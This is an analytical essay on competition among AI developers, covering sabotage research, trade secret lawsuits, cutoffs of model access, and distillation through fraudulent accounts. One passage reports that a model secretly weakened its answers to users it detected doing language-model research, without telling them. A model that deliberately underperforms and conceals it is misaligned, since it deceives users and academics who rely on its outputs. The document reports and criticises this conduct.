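Field studies of sabotage are rare because saboteurs hide what they do. Football is an exception, since referees record some of the misconduct. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied a rule change that increased the reward for winning matches, comparing teams' behaviour with their behaviour in another competition where the reward had stayed the same. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that the teams attacked more but also collected more yellow cards, and Carpenter and colleagues add that they scored no more goals overall. Yellow cards are a rough measure of sabotage, but the misconduct they record does harm a rival.

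Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey surveyed Australian manufacturing workers, who reported less help among colleagues where promotion incentives were strong. Refusing to help is a mild form of sabotage, and the answers might also reflect how much people liked their colleagues.

The largest field study, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013), analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more local competitors passed considerably more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The researchers conclude that competition pushes facilities to illegally pass cars that should fail. They inferred this from pass rates because no one observed the tests.

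These garages gave customers something they wanted that made the air dirtier for the public. Honest garages lost business as a result, much as an owner does in Shleifer's example of child labour, even though the garages were not attacking each other. An AI developer that weakened its safeguards to please customers would put its competitors in a similar position without doing anything to them directly.

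Expert opinion about AI also focuses more on harm to the public than on harm to rivals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. The experts rated 24 risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Competitive dynamics" and AI systems with dangerous capabilities both received the highest score, 3.49.

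The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics will cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments take no new measures. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, their estimate was between 5% and 10%.

The survey defined competitive dynamics as racing that makes companies or states more likely to release unsafe systems, so the score does not cover theft, lawsuits or smears. Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, but they say it had no influence on the results.

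### How much carries over to AI companies

The most obvious difference is that a student competing for $25 has far less at stake than an executive whose company may be worth a trillion dollars. The sabotage experiments suggest that larger prizes bring more sabotage, but Harbring and Irlenbusch tested only a narrow range of small prizes, and even there they found about half the increase that theory predicted. Their results can't be used to estimate the effect of a prize worth billions.

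Laboratory players also face almost no punishment. In the envelope experiment, a student who reported zero for a rival lost nothing. A developer that does the equivalent risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation, and its employees may refuse to help or tell someone about it. These risks would make companies better behaved than students. But the researchers in these experiments see everything the players do, and people may behave worse when they think nobody is watching.

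Companies also decide differently from individuals. A lawyer, a manager and an engineer may all have to agree before a company harms a rival, so any of them could stop it, but each could also leave the moral question to the others. None of the experiments tests decisions made this way. The players were also mostly strangers, while several leaders of rival AI developers have worked together. Huber and colleagues note that people may care more about the result when they know their competitor, but it isn't clear whether this would make them kinder.

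The experiments are more useful for showing which conditions matter. In both sabotage studies, some people harmed a competitor even when they gained nothing from it, so the lack of an obvious motive is weak evidence of a developer's innocence. People sabotaged slightly less when the act was described plainly, which is a reason to be wary of companies that use neutral terms for questionable acts, such as calling it "competitive research" to question a rival's engineers about secrets.

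The effect of communication is harder to apply to AI developers. Rivals can talk to each other, but competition law limits what they may agree on, and they have no common employer to make the prizes more equal. Cooperation in the experiment also lasted only while the players expected to meet again. Askell and colleagues doubt that the AI race has a finishing line, and a race without one would favour restraint. But a developer that believes the decisive model is only months away may behave as if it were in the last round.

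## Taking a rival's secrets by hiring its staff

A researcher who joins a competing developer brings what she remembers, and some researchers also bring files. Memory is harder for the law to deal with, because forbidding a researcher to use what she knows would come close to forbidding her to work in the field. If she spent a year learning that a training method doesn't work, she will steer her new team away from it without copying anything, and her new employer will save computing time that the old one paid for.

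Files hold detail that nobody can memorise, such as source code, and copying them usually leaves a record in the company's security logs. Most of the evidence in the four disputes below therefore concerns files, even though what people remember may be worth more. But the logs don't show why someone copied a file. An engineer might have wanted to keep a copy of his own work, or a recruiter might have asked him for the file.

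### When the hiring company is liable

Most of these disputes fall under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law. The owner must show that it had a trade secret and that someone misappropriated it. According to the summary of the law in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, people misappropriate a secret if they acquire it knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, or if they disclose or use it without consent after obtaining it improperly. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy.

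An employee who copies source code on his way out easily fits this definition. His new employer fits it only if the company is linked to the secret. The company may have acquired or used the secret while knowing enough about where it came from, or it may have induced the employee to take it. It may also be liable for what its staff do in their jobs, such as building a product with a former employer's code.

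OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) describes two earlier Californian rulings, picked by its lawyers to help OpenAI, on whether a claim over stolen secrets can proceed against an employee's new employer. The logistics company Flexport alleged that a former employee had kept its secrets and that his new employer had launched a product that worked much like the stolen code. The judge let the claim go ahead. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, an employee had allegedly downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and returned nothing, and his new employer would not confirm that it had investigated him. The judge still dismissed the claim against the new employer because, unlike in Flexport's case, nothing indicated that he had used the files after he started work there.

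Employers generally have to show more than that a former employee knows their secrets. Some American courts accept a theory called inevitable disclosure, which holds that a person in a similar job cannot help using what he knows, but federal judges in San Francisco, the court district where all the 2026 cases are, have rejected it. The act also forbids judges to block someone from taking a job merely because of what he knows. California voids agreements not to work for a competitor, which leaves trade secret law as one of the few tools an employer has, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. Companies filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the act took effect.

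A company that sues must also describe facts that make its claim plausible, not just possible, before it can demand the other side's documents. If an innocent explanation is equally plausible, the company needs facts that tend to rule it out. This protects employers from speculative suits, but it makes suing harder for real victims, because a recruiter who asks for files does so in private messages that the victim can't see.

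### Waymo v. Uber

A dispute over self-driving cars shaped how the technology industry thinks about taking a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, a separate company. In December 2015 he downloaded about 14,000 files, many about the laser sensors the cars use to measure distance. He resigned the next month and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought later in 2016.

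Waymo saw a drawing of Uber's sensor circuit board by accident, when a supplier copied a Waymo employee into an email that contained it. Waymo thought the board looked very much like its own and sued Uber in February 2017.

Before the purchase went through, Uber had a forensic firm examine Levandowski's devices. According to the firm's report, he told Uber that he had found five discs of Google material at home. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, answered that Uber wanted nothing to do with them, and Levandowski said that he had destroyed them. But Uber had also promised to protect him against claims over past misconduct that he disclosed to it, which suggests it suspected there was some. In May 2017, in a preliminary ruling before trial, Judge William Alsup wrote that Uber had hired Levandowski although it knew or should have known that he had the files, and ordered Uber to keep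 him away from its laser sensor work. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets and fired Levandowski the same month.

Uber settled in February 2018, during the first week of the trial, by giving Waymo 0.34% of its shares, then worth about $245 million, and promising not to use Waymo's confidential information. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick, expressed regret but said he did not believe any secrets had reached Uber.

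Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019, and in 2020 he pleaded guilty to stealing one document, which tracked the project's progress. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. In a separate dispute over his contract, arbitrators ordered him to pay Google about $179 million, and he filed for bankruptcy. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. Uber's part in the theft is still disputed.

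### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train Grok. According to xAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on July 25, 2025, the same day he received the last of about $7 million for shares in the company. xAI says he resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on his last day signed a statement that he had returned everything. The company says it discovered the copying on August 11 in a routine check of its security logs.

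The strongest evidence is Li's reported confession. According to xAI, he met its representatives twice with his criminal lawyer, admitted taking the files and hiding it by deleting logs and renaming files, and wrote the admission out by hand. He then agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed a week earlier, and that his lawyer said Li didn't remember it.

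A written admission would be hard for Li to explain away, but xAI's description of the document may not be accurate. Brittain's *Elon Musk's xAI accuses rival OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* reports that Li had not yet responded to the allegations in late September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reports that his lawyer conceded early in a September 2 hearing that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, and warned that its terms could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. Such an order keeps things as they are until the court can hear the case properly, so it is not a finding that Li stole anything.

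Li never started work at OpenAI. xAI argued that the files could save OpenAI or another competitor billions of dollars and years of work, but at first it sued only Li.

### xAI v. OpenAI

On September 24, 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's source code and its methods for launching data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of "Mr. Musk's ongoing harassment". Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was already suing it over its change to a for-profit company.

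xAI pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI, and its evidence against them varied widely. Besides Li, it accused Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer, of copying source code to a personal device. OpenAI replied that, on xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before he started his new job. Two others admitted keeping work chats on their own devices and later sharing them with an unidentified third party, as Courthouse News summarises the case. One tried to open an internal xAI document after joining OpenAI and failed. Two were not accused of taking anything. A finance executive had refused to sign a leaving statement and replied with profanity, which may be rude but is not evidence of theft.

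xAI's best attempt to link OpenAI to the copying was a matter of timing. An OpenAI recruiter had messaged Li about a link, which xAI believed led to online storage, and the next day Li uploaded xAI's code. But he uploaded it to his own account. OpenAI said that the link led to a folder of paperwork about pay and benefits, and pointed out that xAI never alleged that Li could upload anything to it.

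Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on February 24, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". She wrote that xAI pointed only to eight people who had left at around the same time. She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of them, but it had sued only OpenAI. She gave xAI three weeks to try again. xAI asked for six months to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused because a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

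By the end, xAI had narrowed its case to the allegation that Li, in a recruiting presentation to OpenAI, had revealed how xAI carried out the later stages of Grok 4's training. These included reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting rewards for good answers. On June 15 Lin dismissed this version too, and Mondaq describes two reasons.

xAI alleged that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". This would count against OpenAI only if its engineers understood that the word referred to xAI's information, and not to Li's promise to keep OpenAI's hiring process private. They would also have had to recognise the material as a trade secret, and companies often mark material as confidential when it is merely sensitive. xAI had no facts to rule out an innocent explanation on either point.

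Lin also ruled on broader grounds that even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only listened, and a company does not legally acquire a secret by passively receiving it. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not encouraging theft either, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

This is fair to an interviewer who hears a secret without wanting to. But an unscrupulous company could take advantage of it by asking candidates open questions about their recent work, never requesting a document, and letting them talk. A company that later knowingly uses a secret can still be liable, but an outsider would struggle to find out. None of this shows that OpenAI did so. It had told the court in October 2025 that an interview presentation by Li, which xAI dated to July 13, never took place. Lin did not have to decide whether it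 did, because she was judging only what xAI alleged.

The judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again, and said that continuing would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). xAI gave notice on July 13 that it would appeal, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

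Hours later, OpenAI asked for $1,041,859.90 in legal fees. To win them, it had to show that xAI's claim was baseless and brought in bad faith. OpenAI said it had written to xAI before the suit to say there was no evidence and to ask for any facts xAI had. It also complained that Musk had posted about the suit before OpenAI's lawyers had a copy. xAI replied that it had relied on evidence that former employees took its information. On September 30, the judge refused the fees because the allegations, though insufficient, were not "objectively specious", according to *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026).

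### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's suit against OpenAI contains the most detailed accusations yet about how an AI developer recruits, though Apple is not itself an AI developer in the sense used here. The two companies were partners until recently. Apple had built ChatGPT into its products, and OpenAI then decided to sell its own devices. In 2025 OpenAI bought io Products, a hardware company started by the former Apple designer Jony Ive and others, including Tang Tan, who had worked at Apple for 24 years. Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer.

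Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and an engineer named Chang Liu on July 10, 2026, less than a month after Lin's second ruling. Apple says Tan used its internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products. He allegedly told people who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell", along with prototypes and design files. One candidate reportedly said he hadn't known anyone could take such things out of the office.

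Apple also says that Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document about the security checks it runs on departing staff. If that is true, it is damaging for OpenAI, because they could hardly say they didn't know Apple wanted to protect its information.

Apple says Liu kept his work laptop, used a software flaw to get into Apple's network after he had left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. He allegedly told a friend who was still at Apple that he found this funny, and advised her on how to copy files without alerting the security team. Apple also accuses OpenAI of getting one of its suppliers to use a secret metal-finishing technique by letting the supplier believe that Apple had agreed. That would be plain deception, and it would wrong the supplier as well as Apple.

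These are allegations, and OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny wrongdoing. OpenAI said that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", and in October it told the court that it does not need Apple's because it is building a new kind of device. The three say that Apple's case depends on its unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

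In October, a judge in Apple's trade secret case ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents faster than usual and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

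Apple now says that the court has "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. Larson, in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*, writes that OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but only after the judge said he was likely to act. Both accounts could be true, because judges often turn an agreement between the parties into an order. Under either account, no court has found that OpenAI used Apple's information.

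OpenAI responded on November 27 with counterclaims, saying that a former Apple employee worked at OpenAI for six months, learned about an unreleased device and OpenAI's future hardware plans, and then returned to Apple. In October, OpenAI had said that he sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, including images of devices and details of suppliers. It now suggests that taking the files may have been his reason for joining. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's information, and said in October that its own investigation had found none, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*.

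OpenAI's counterclaims also accuse Apple of making suppliers name the workers on OpenAI's projects who have Apple experience, and of then trying to keep people who have worked for OpenAI off Apple's jobs. One finishing company allegedly moved OpenAI's work to the night shift under pressure from Apple, which increased OpenAI's costs. If OpenAI can prove this, it is a clear case of raising a rival's costs, because making the parts at night doesn't benefit customers. Apple denies trying to suppress competition in AI devices.

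OpenAI's third complaint is that Apple encourages employees to use personal devices and accounts for work, makes it hard to separate personal from work material when they leave, and keeps access to those devices and accounts afterwards. OpenAI calls this "a trap" that lets Apple accuse almost anyone of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*.

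Three days later Apple filed to expand its suit. According to Mekelburg, in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*, Apple now lists 481 secrets it says were stolen. It also alleges that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account to a personal computer, and obscured confidentiality markings on documents. The 481 figure is Apple's own count, and a company can count the same project as five secrets or fifty.

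OpenAI's "trap" theory could explain why a man who spent 24 years at Apple had many of its files on a personal machine. It doesn't explain hidden markings well, or entering Apple's network months after leaving, so the case against the two men may depend on whether Apple can prove those details. The trial is due to start on July 19, 2027.

### Files, instructions and departures

| Dispute | What staff took | What links the hiring company to it | Result so far |
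|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo v. Uber | About 14,000 files; Levandowski admitted stealing one document | Uber heard about the Google discs before buying his company | Settled; Uber denied using secrets |
| xAI v. Li | Confidential files; xAI reports a handwritten admission | OpenAI had offered Li a job, but he never started | Temporary restraining order against Li |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code, allegedly copied by Li and Fraiture | Recruiter's messages and an alleged interview slide | Dismissed twice; xAI gave notice of appeal |
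| Apple v. OpenAI | 481 alleged secrets | Alleged requests to bring parts, and a leaked guide to exit checks | Trial due in July 2027; OpenAI denies the claims |
| OpenAI's counterclaim | More than 100 files, allegedly sent to personal accounts | Apple rehired the man | No ruling; Apple denies the claim |

A group of people leaving for the same competitor proves almost nothing, because colleagues follow each other and an employer that pays well will attract several people from one team. OpenAI says that 400 people have moved to it from Apple, and nobody supposes that all of them stole secrets. Copied files are good evidence against the person who copied them, but weak evidence against the new employer unless there is some sign that it asked for them, knew about them or used them. Only Waymo and Apple have offered much evidence of that kind.

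Waymo and Apple also had physical products to point to. One can compare two circuit boards, or ask a supplier what finish it applied and on whose instructions. A better way of training a language model leaves no visible part to inspect. The rival's next model is better, but its own researchers may have found the improvement themselves. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how xAI could ever have proved that OpenAI used its secrets, a question that Lin's dismissal left unanswered. Courts will therefore probably miss more theft of training methods than of hardware designs, and the lack of a ruling against an AI developer is poor evidence of how often such theft happens.

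### Lawsuits that keep people from leaving

A company that loses staff can also use the courts to frighten those who remain. OpenAI accused xAI of this in 2025 and now accuses Apple of it. The tactic can work even if the company doesn't win. OpenAI's fee request includes lawyers who charge up to $1,573 an hour, and 100 hours at that rate would cost an engineer about $157,000. Someone with a good offer from a rival might turn it down to avoid even a small chance of that.

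Some of xAI's conduct fits the accusation. Its complaint named people it did not accuse of taking anything, and OpenAI asked the judge to strike those passages. xAI also sued before it had evidence against OpenAI, then asked for time to look for some. But Li's reported confession gave xAI reason to worry about where its code had gone, and the judge's refusal to award fees shows that she did not think the suit was baseless. A company with a genuine grievance may file much the same complaint as one trying to scare its staff.

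Apple's position is stronger on the facts it alleges, because it names two people and says what each of them did. Such a suit should worry people who are thinking of copying files and hardly anyone else. But if Apple is monitoring former employees' accounts, as OpenAI claims, everyone who leaves Apple has reason to be afraid, whether or not they took anything.

Apple and OpenAI have each argued opposite positions when it suited them, so it is hard to take either company's principles at face value. Mondaq notes that Apple won a 2020 California case, *Hooked Media v. Apple*, as the company that had done the hiring. The court held that stopping people from using their own knowledge in a new job would amount to an after-the-fact ban on competing. OpenAI told Lin that suspicious timing was not evidence of a plot, but a year later it cited the "timing" of its own employee's move to Apple as a sign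 that he had come to steal, though it also alleges that he sent files to himself.

The October agreement between Apple and OpenAI shows that a company can protect its secrets without keeping anyone from a job. OpenAI promised not to use the disputed material and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, a small number compared with the 400 who moved. xAI tried something similar with Li before suing him, but says the attempt failed because of a missing password.

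## Copying a rival's model and cutting off its access

A developer can learn from a rival without hiring anyone, because rivals sell access to their best models to almost anyone who pays. Other companies use those models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. The makers of Cursor and Windsurf, two popular coding tools, built their products around models they bought this way from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it competes with these customers.

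Developers sell model access to rivals because a rival they refuse will usually buy from another developer. But the supplier can then weaken the rival by cutting off its access, and the rival can use the model's answers to build a replacement.

### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs* why a company can profit from making a competitor's inputs more expensive, slower to get or unavailable. Economists had worried more about predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a competitor goes bankrupt and then has to earn the money back. Raising a competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business.

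Suppose companies A and B sell coding tools that cost $10 a unit to supply. Each sells 100 units, minus 2 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1 for every dollar of the other's price. If each sets its most profitable price given what the other charges, both charge $40, sell 60 units and make a profit of $1,800.

B's tool runs on A's model. A cuts off B's access, and B's costs rise to $25 a unit because the replacement model is more expensive. B raises its price to $48 and loses some customers to A, which can raise its own price to $42 and still sell more. Customers pay more for either tool, and A makes a profit of $2,048 on 64 units while B makes $1,058 on 46.

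A also gives up whatever it earned by selling the model to B, so the cutoff is worthwhile only if those earnings were less than the $248 A gains. A could afford some extra cost of its own, since it would still earn about $1,873 if the cutoff added $3 a unit to its costs. A's gain depends mostly on how easily B can replace the model. If B's costs rose by only $1, A would gain about $16.

OpenAI's claim that Apple pushed its parts onto a supplier's night shift describes the same tactic. American antitrust law rarely prohibits a company from limiting a rival's access simply by refusing to sell to it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company without monopoly aims may choose its customers. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint lift ticket with the fourth, then refused to sell that rival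 tickets even at the full retail price. In 2004 the Court described that case as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law.

A developer would need monopoly power, or something close to it, for the exception to apply, and no developer has led the market for long. Technology companies have used this freedom before. Facebook cut off Vine, a video app that Twitter owned, and in 2025 Salesforce limited the data that competitors could get from its messaging service Slack, according to The American Bazaar. The US government later sued Facebook, partly over such cutoffs. In 2021 a judge dismissed that part of the case because companies may generally refuse to deal with competitors and the cutoffs were years old.

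### Anthropic and Windsurf

In early June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew almost all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). It could still get some capacity from companies that resell Claude, but not enough, so it stopped offering the models directly to users on free and trial plans. Those users could continue using them only by buying access from Anthropic. To keep them as customers, Windsurf discounted Google's Gemini.

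Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf answered that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

Anthropic may well have been short of computing power, but that doesn't explain why it cut Windsurf's access in particular, or why access returned under a new owner. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the business. By early August, Cognition was announcing that Windsurf had full access to Claude again, The American Bazaar reports. The change of owner should not have mattered much if capacity had been the main problem. Kaplan openly acknowledged the competitive motive.

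Anthropic was competing hard when it declined to supply OpenAI. The short notice it gave Windsurf is harder to defend, because OpenAI never acquired Windsurf. A few weeks' warning would have done Anthropic little harm and given Windsurf time to arrange a replacement.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, creative writing and the handling of dangerous requests, according to a WIRED report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code ahead of the imminent launch of GPT-5.

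Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering and the use of Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said Anthropic's decision to cut off its access was disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Anthropic agreed that comparing models is standard practice and said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception seems to cover most of what WIRED described, apart from the use of Claude Code to write software. Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Taken literally, the clause would stop any programmer at a competing company from using Claude at work, and a rule that broad lets the supplier choose whom to enforce it against.

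The timing doesn't show why Anthropic cut off access, because the coming launch gave OpenAI a reason to use Claude heavily and Anthropic a reason to stop it.

OpenAI's services agreement also generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI says xAI's terms are much the same.

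### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, and limited its use for developing competing language models. At first Anthropic weakened its answers to people it detected doing language model research, without telling them, according to Andrew Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). After a backlash it began to tell users when it did this, but it kept the limits.

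Ng once led Google Brain, which he credits with publishing the transformer design. He objects that Anthropic, like everyone else in AI, has benefited from research others gave away. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools. Anthropic argued that it would be unsafe to help others make advances in AI, but Ng thinks the company used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors.

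His comparison with Microsoft is imperfect, because a word processor doesn't do its user's research and a model may do much of it. Anthropic's position is closer to that of a consulting firm that declines to advise its client's competitor, which is a normal practice. But a consultant who accepted the job and deliberately gave bad advice would be cheating. If Ng's account is accurate, hiding the limits was deception, and it affected everyone who did this research, including academics testing the model. His letter is an opinion piece by a critic, but Anthropic later started telling users about the limits, which supports his account that they had been hidden.

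The timing of the limits also doesn't show whether the motive was safety or competition, because the research that might produce a dangerous model also produces competing ones. Disclosing the limits from the start would have protected the public equally well, so the secrecy is harder to justify on safety grounds than the limits are. Hidden limits may be harder to evade, but they also mislead users who have done nothing wrong.

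Shortly afterwards the American government required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5, including those employed by Anthropic, and Anthropic switched the model off for all users.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, formed a partnership with Cursor in April 2026 that gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It used the option in June and completed the purchase on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide it with future models.

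OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". OpenAI's reasons were that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Musk had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also said that it had to be more careful with Astra, the powerful model it was about to release.

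Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

OpenAI had known about the possible purchase since April but waited until after the sale to cancel. It says the contract allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. The dates are consistent with that explanation, but also with a competitive motive, since Cursor became a competitor's product on the day the sale closed. Losing 5% of its supply would have raised Cursor's costs only slightly, which counts somewhat against the competitive motive, although losing every future OpenAI model might have hurt more.

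Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor after the cutoff by paying OpenAI directly, and the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned. This is somewhat at odds with the worry about misuse, although OpenAI would at least have had a contract with each developer.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

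If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken SpaceX, it would have had little reason to come back with its best model. The outcome fits OpenAI's stated worry better. It also fits ordinary bargaining, in which a supplier threatens to leave to get better terms.

### Which rivals developers cut off

Anthropic did not apply Kaplan's reasoning to Cursor. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal, the Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would increase the computing power for Claude in Cursor and was "excited for what comes next with them at SpaceX". SpaceX makes Grok and competes with Anthropic as directly as OpenAI does. But Anthropic depends on SpaceX for computing power, and it stood to gain any Cursor users that OpenAI lost.

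The two cases suggest that a developer's willingness to supply a competitor depends on what it needs from that competitor, though they are too few to establish a rule. Windsurf's prospective owner had nothing comparable to offer Anthropic, and Windsurf got less than a week's notice. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed, and Cursor spent that time negotiating.

A small company without a custom contract is therefore the most vulnerable to a cutoff. It probably can't negotiate a notice period, and the developer may not need anything from it. Few such companies appear in the public record, perhaps because a start-up gains little by announcing that it has lost its main supplier.

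### The distillation charges

Developers that forbid customers from building competing products are usually worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. To distil someone else's model, a company sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, ideally including the reasoning steps. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades as rewards in training.

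Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can require relatively few examples. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. The Reuters investigation behind that article covered more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Reuters adds that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

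In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies could not have opened accounts openly. They allegedly used resellers that spread requests across thousands of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the charge down by company:

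| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning steps, grades for answers, and replies that avoid censored topics | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and request data that pointed to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, tool use and computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
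| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%. The case against MiniMax is also the most detailed. Anthropic says it watched the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

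The repetitive prompts are better evidence of copying than the quick switch to a new model, which many honest customers also make. Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending variations of one request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, which few ordinary businesses would need to do.

Anthropic described its evidence but didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Its data could show only who asked the questions, not how the answers were used. DeepSeek could have been comparing models, as OpenAI said it was doing in 2025, although requests for grades and for replies that avoid censored topics look more like attempts to collect training material.

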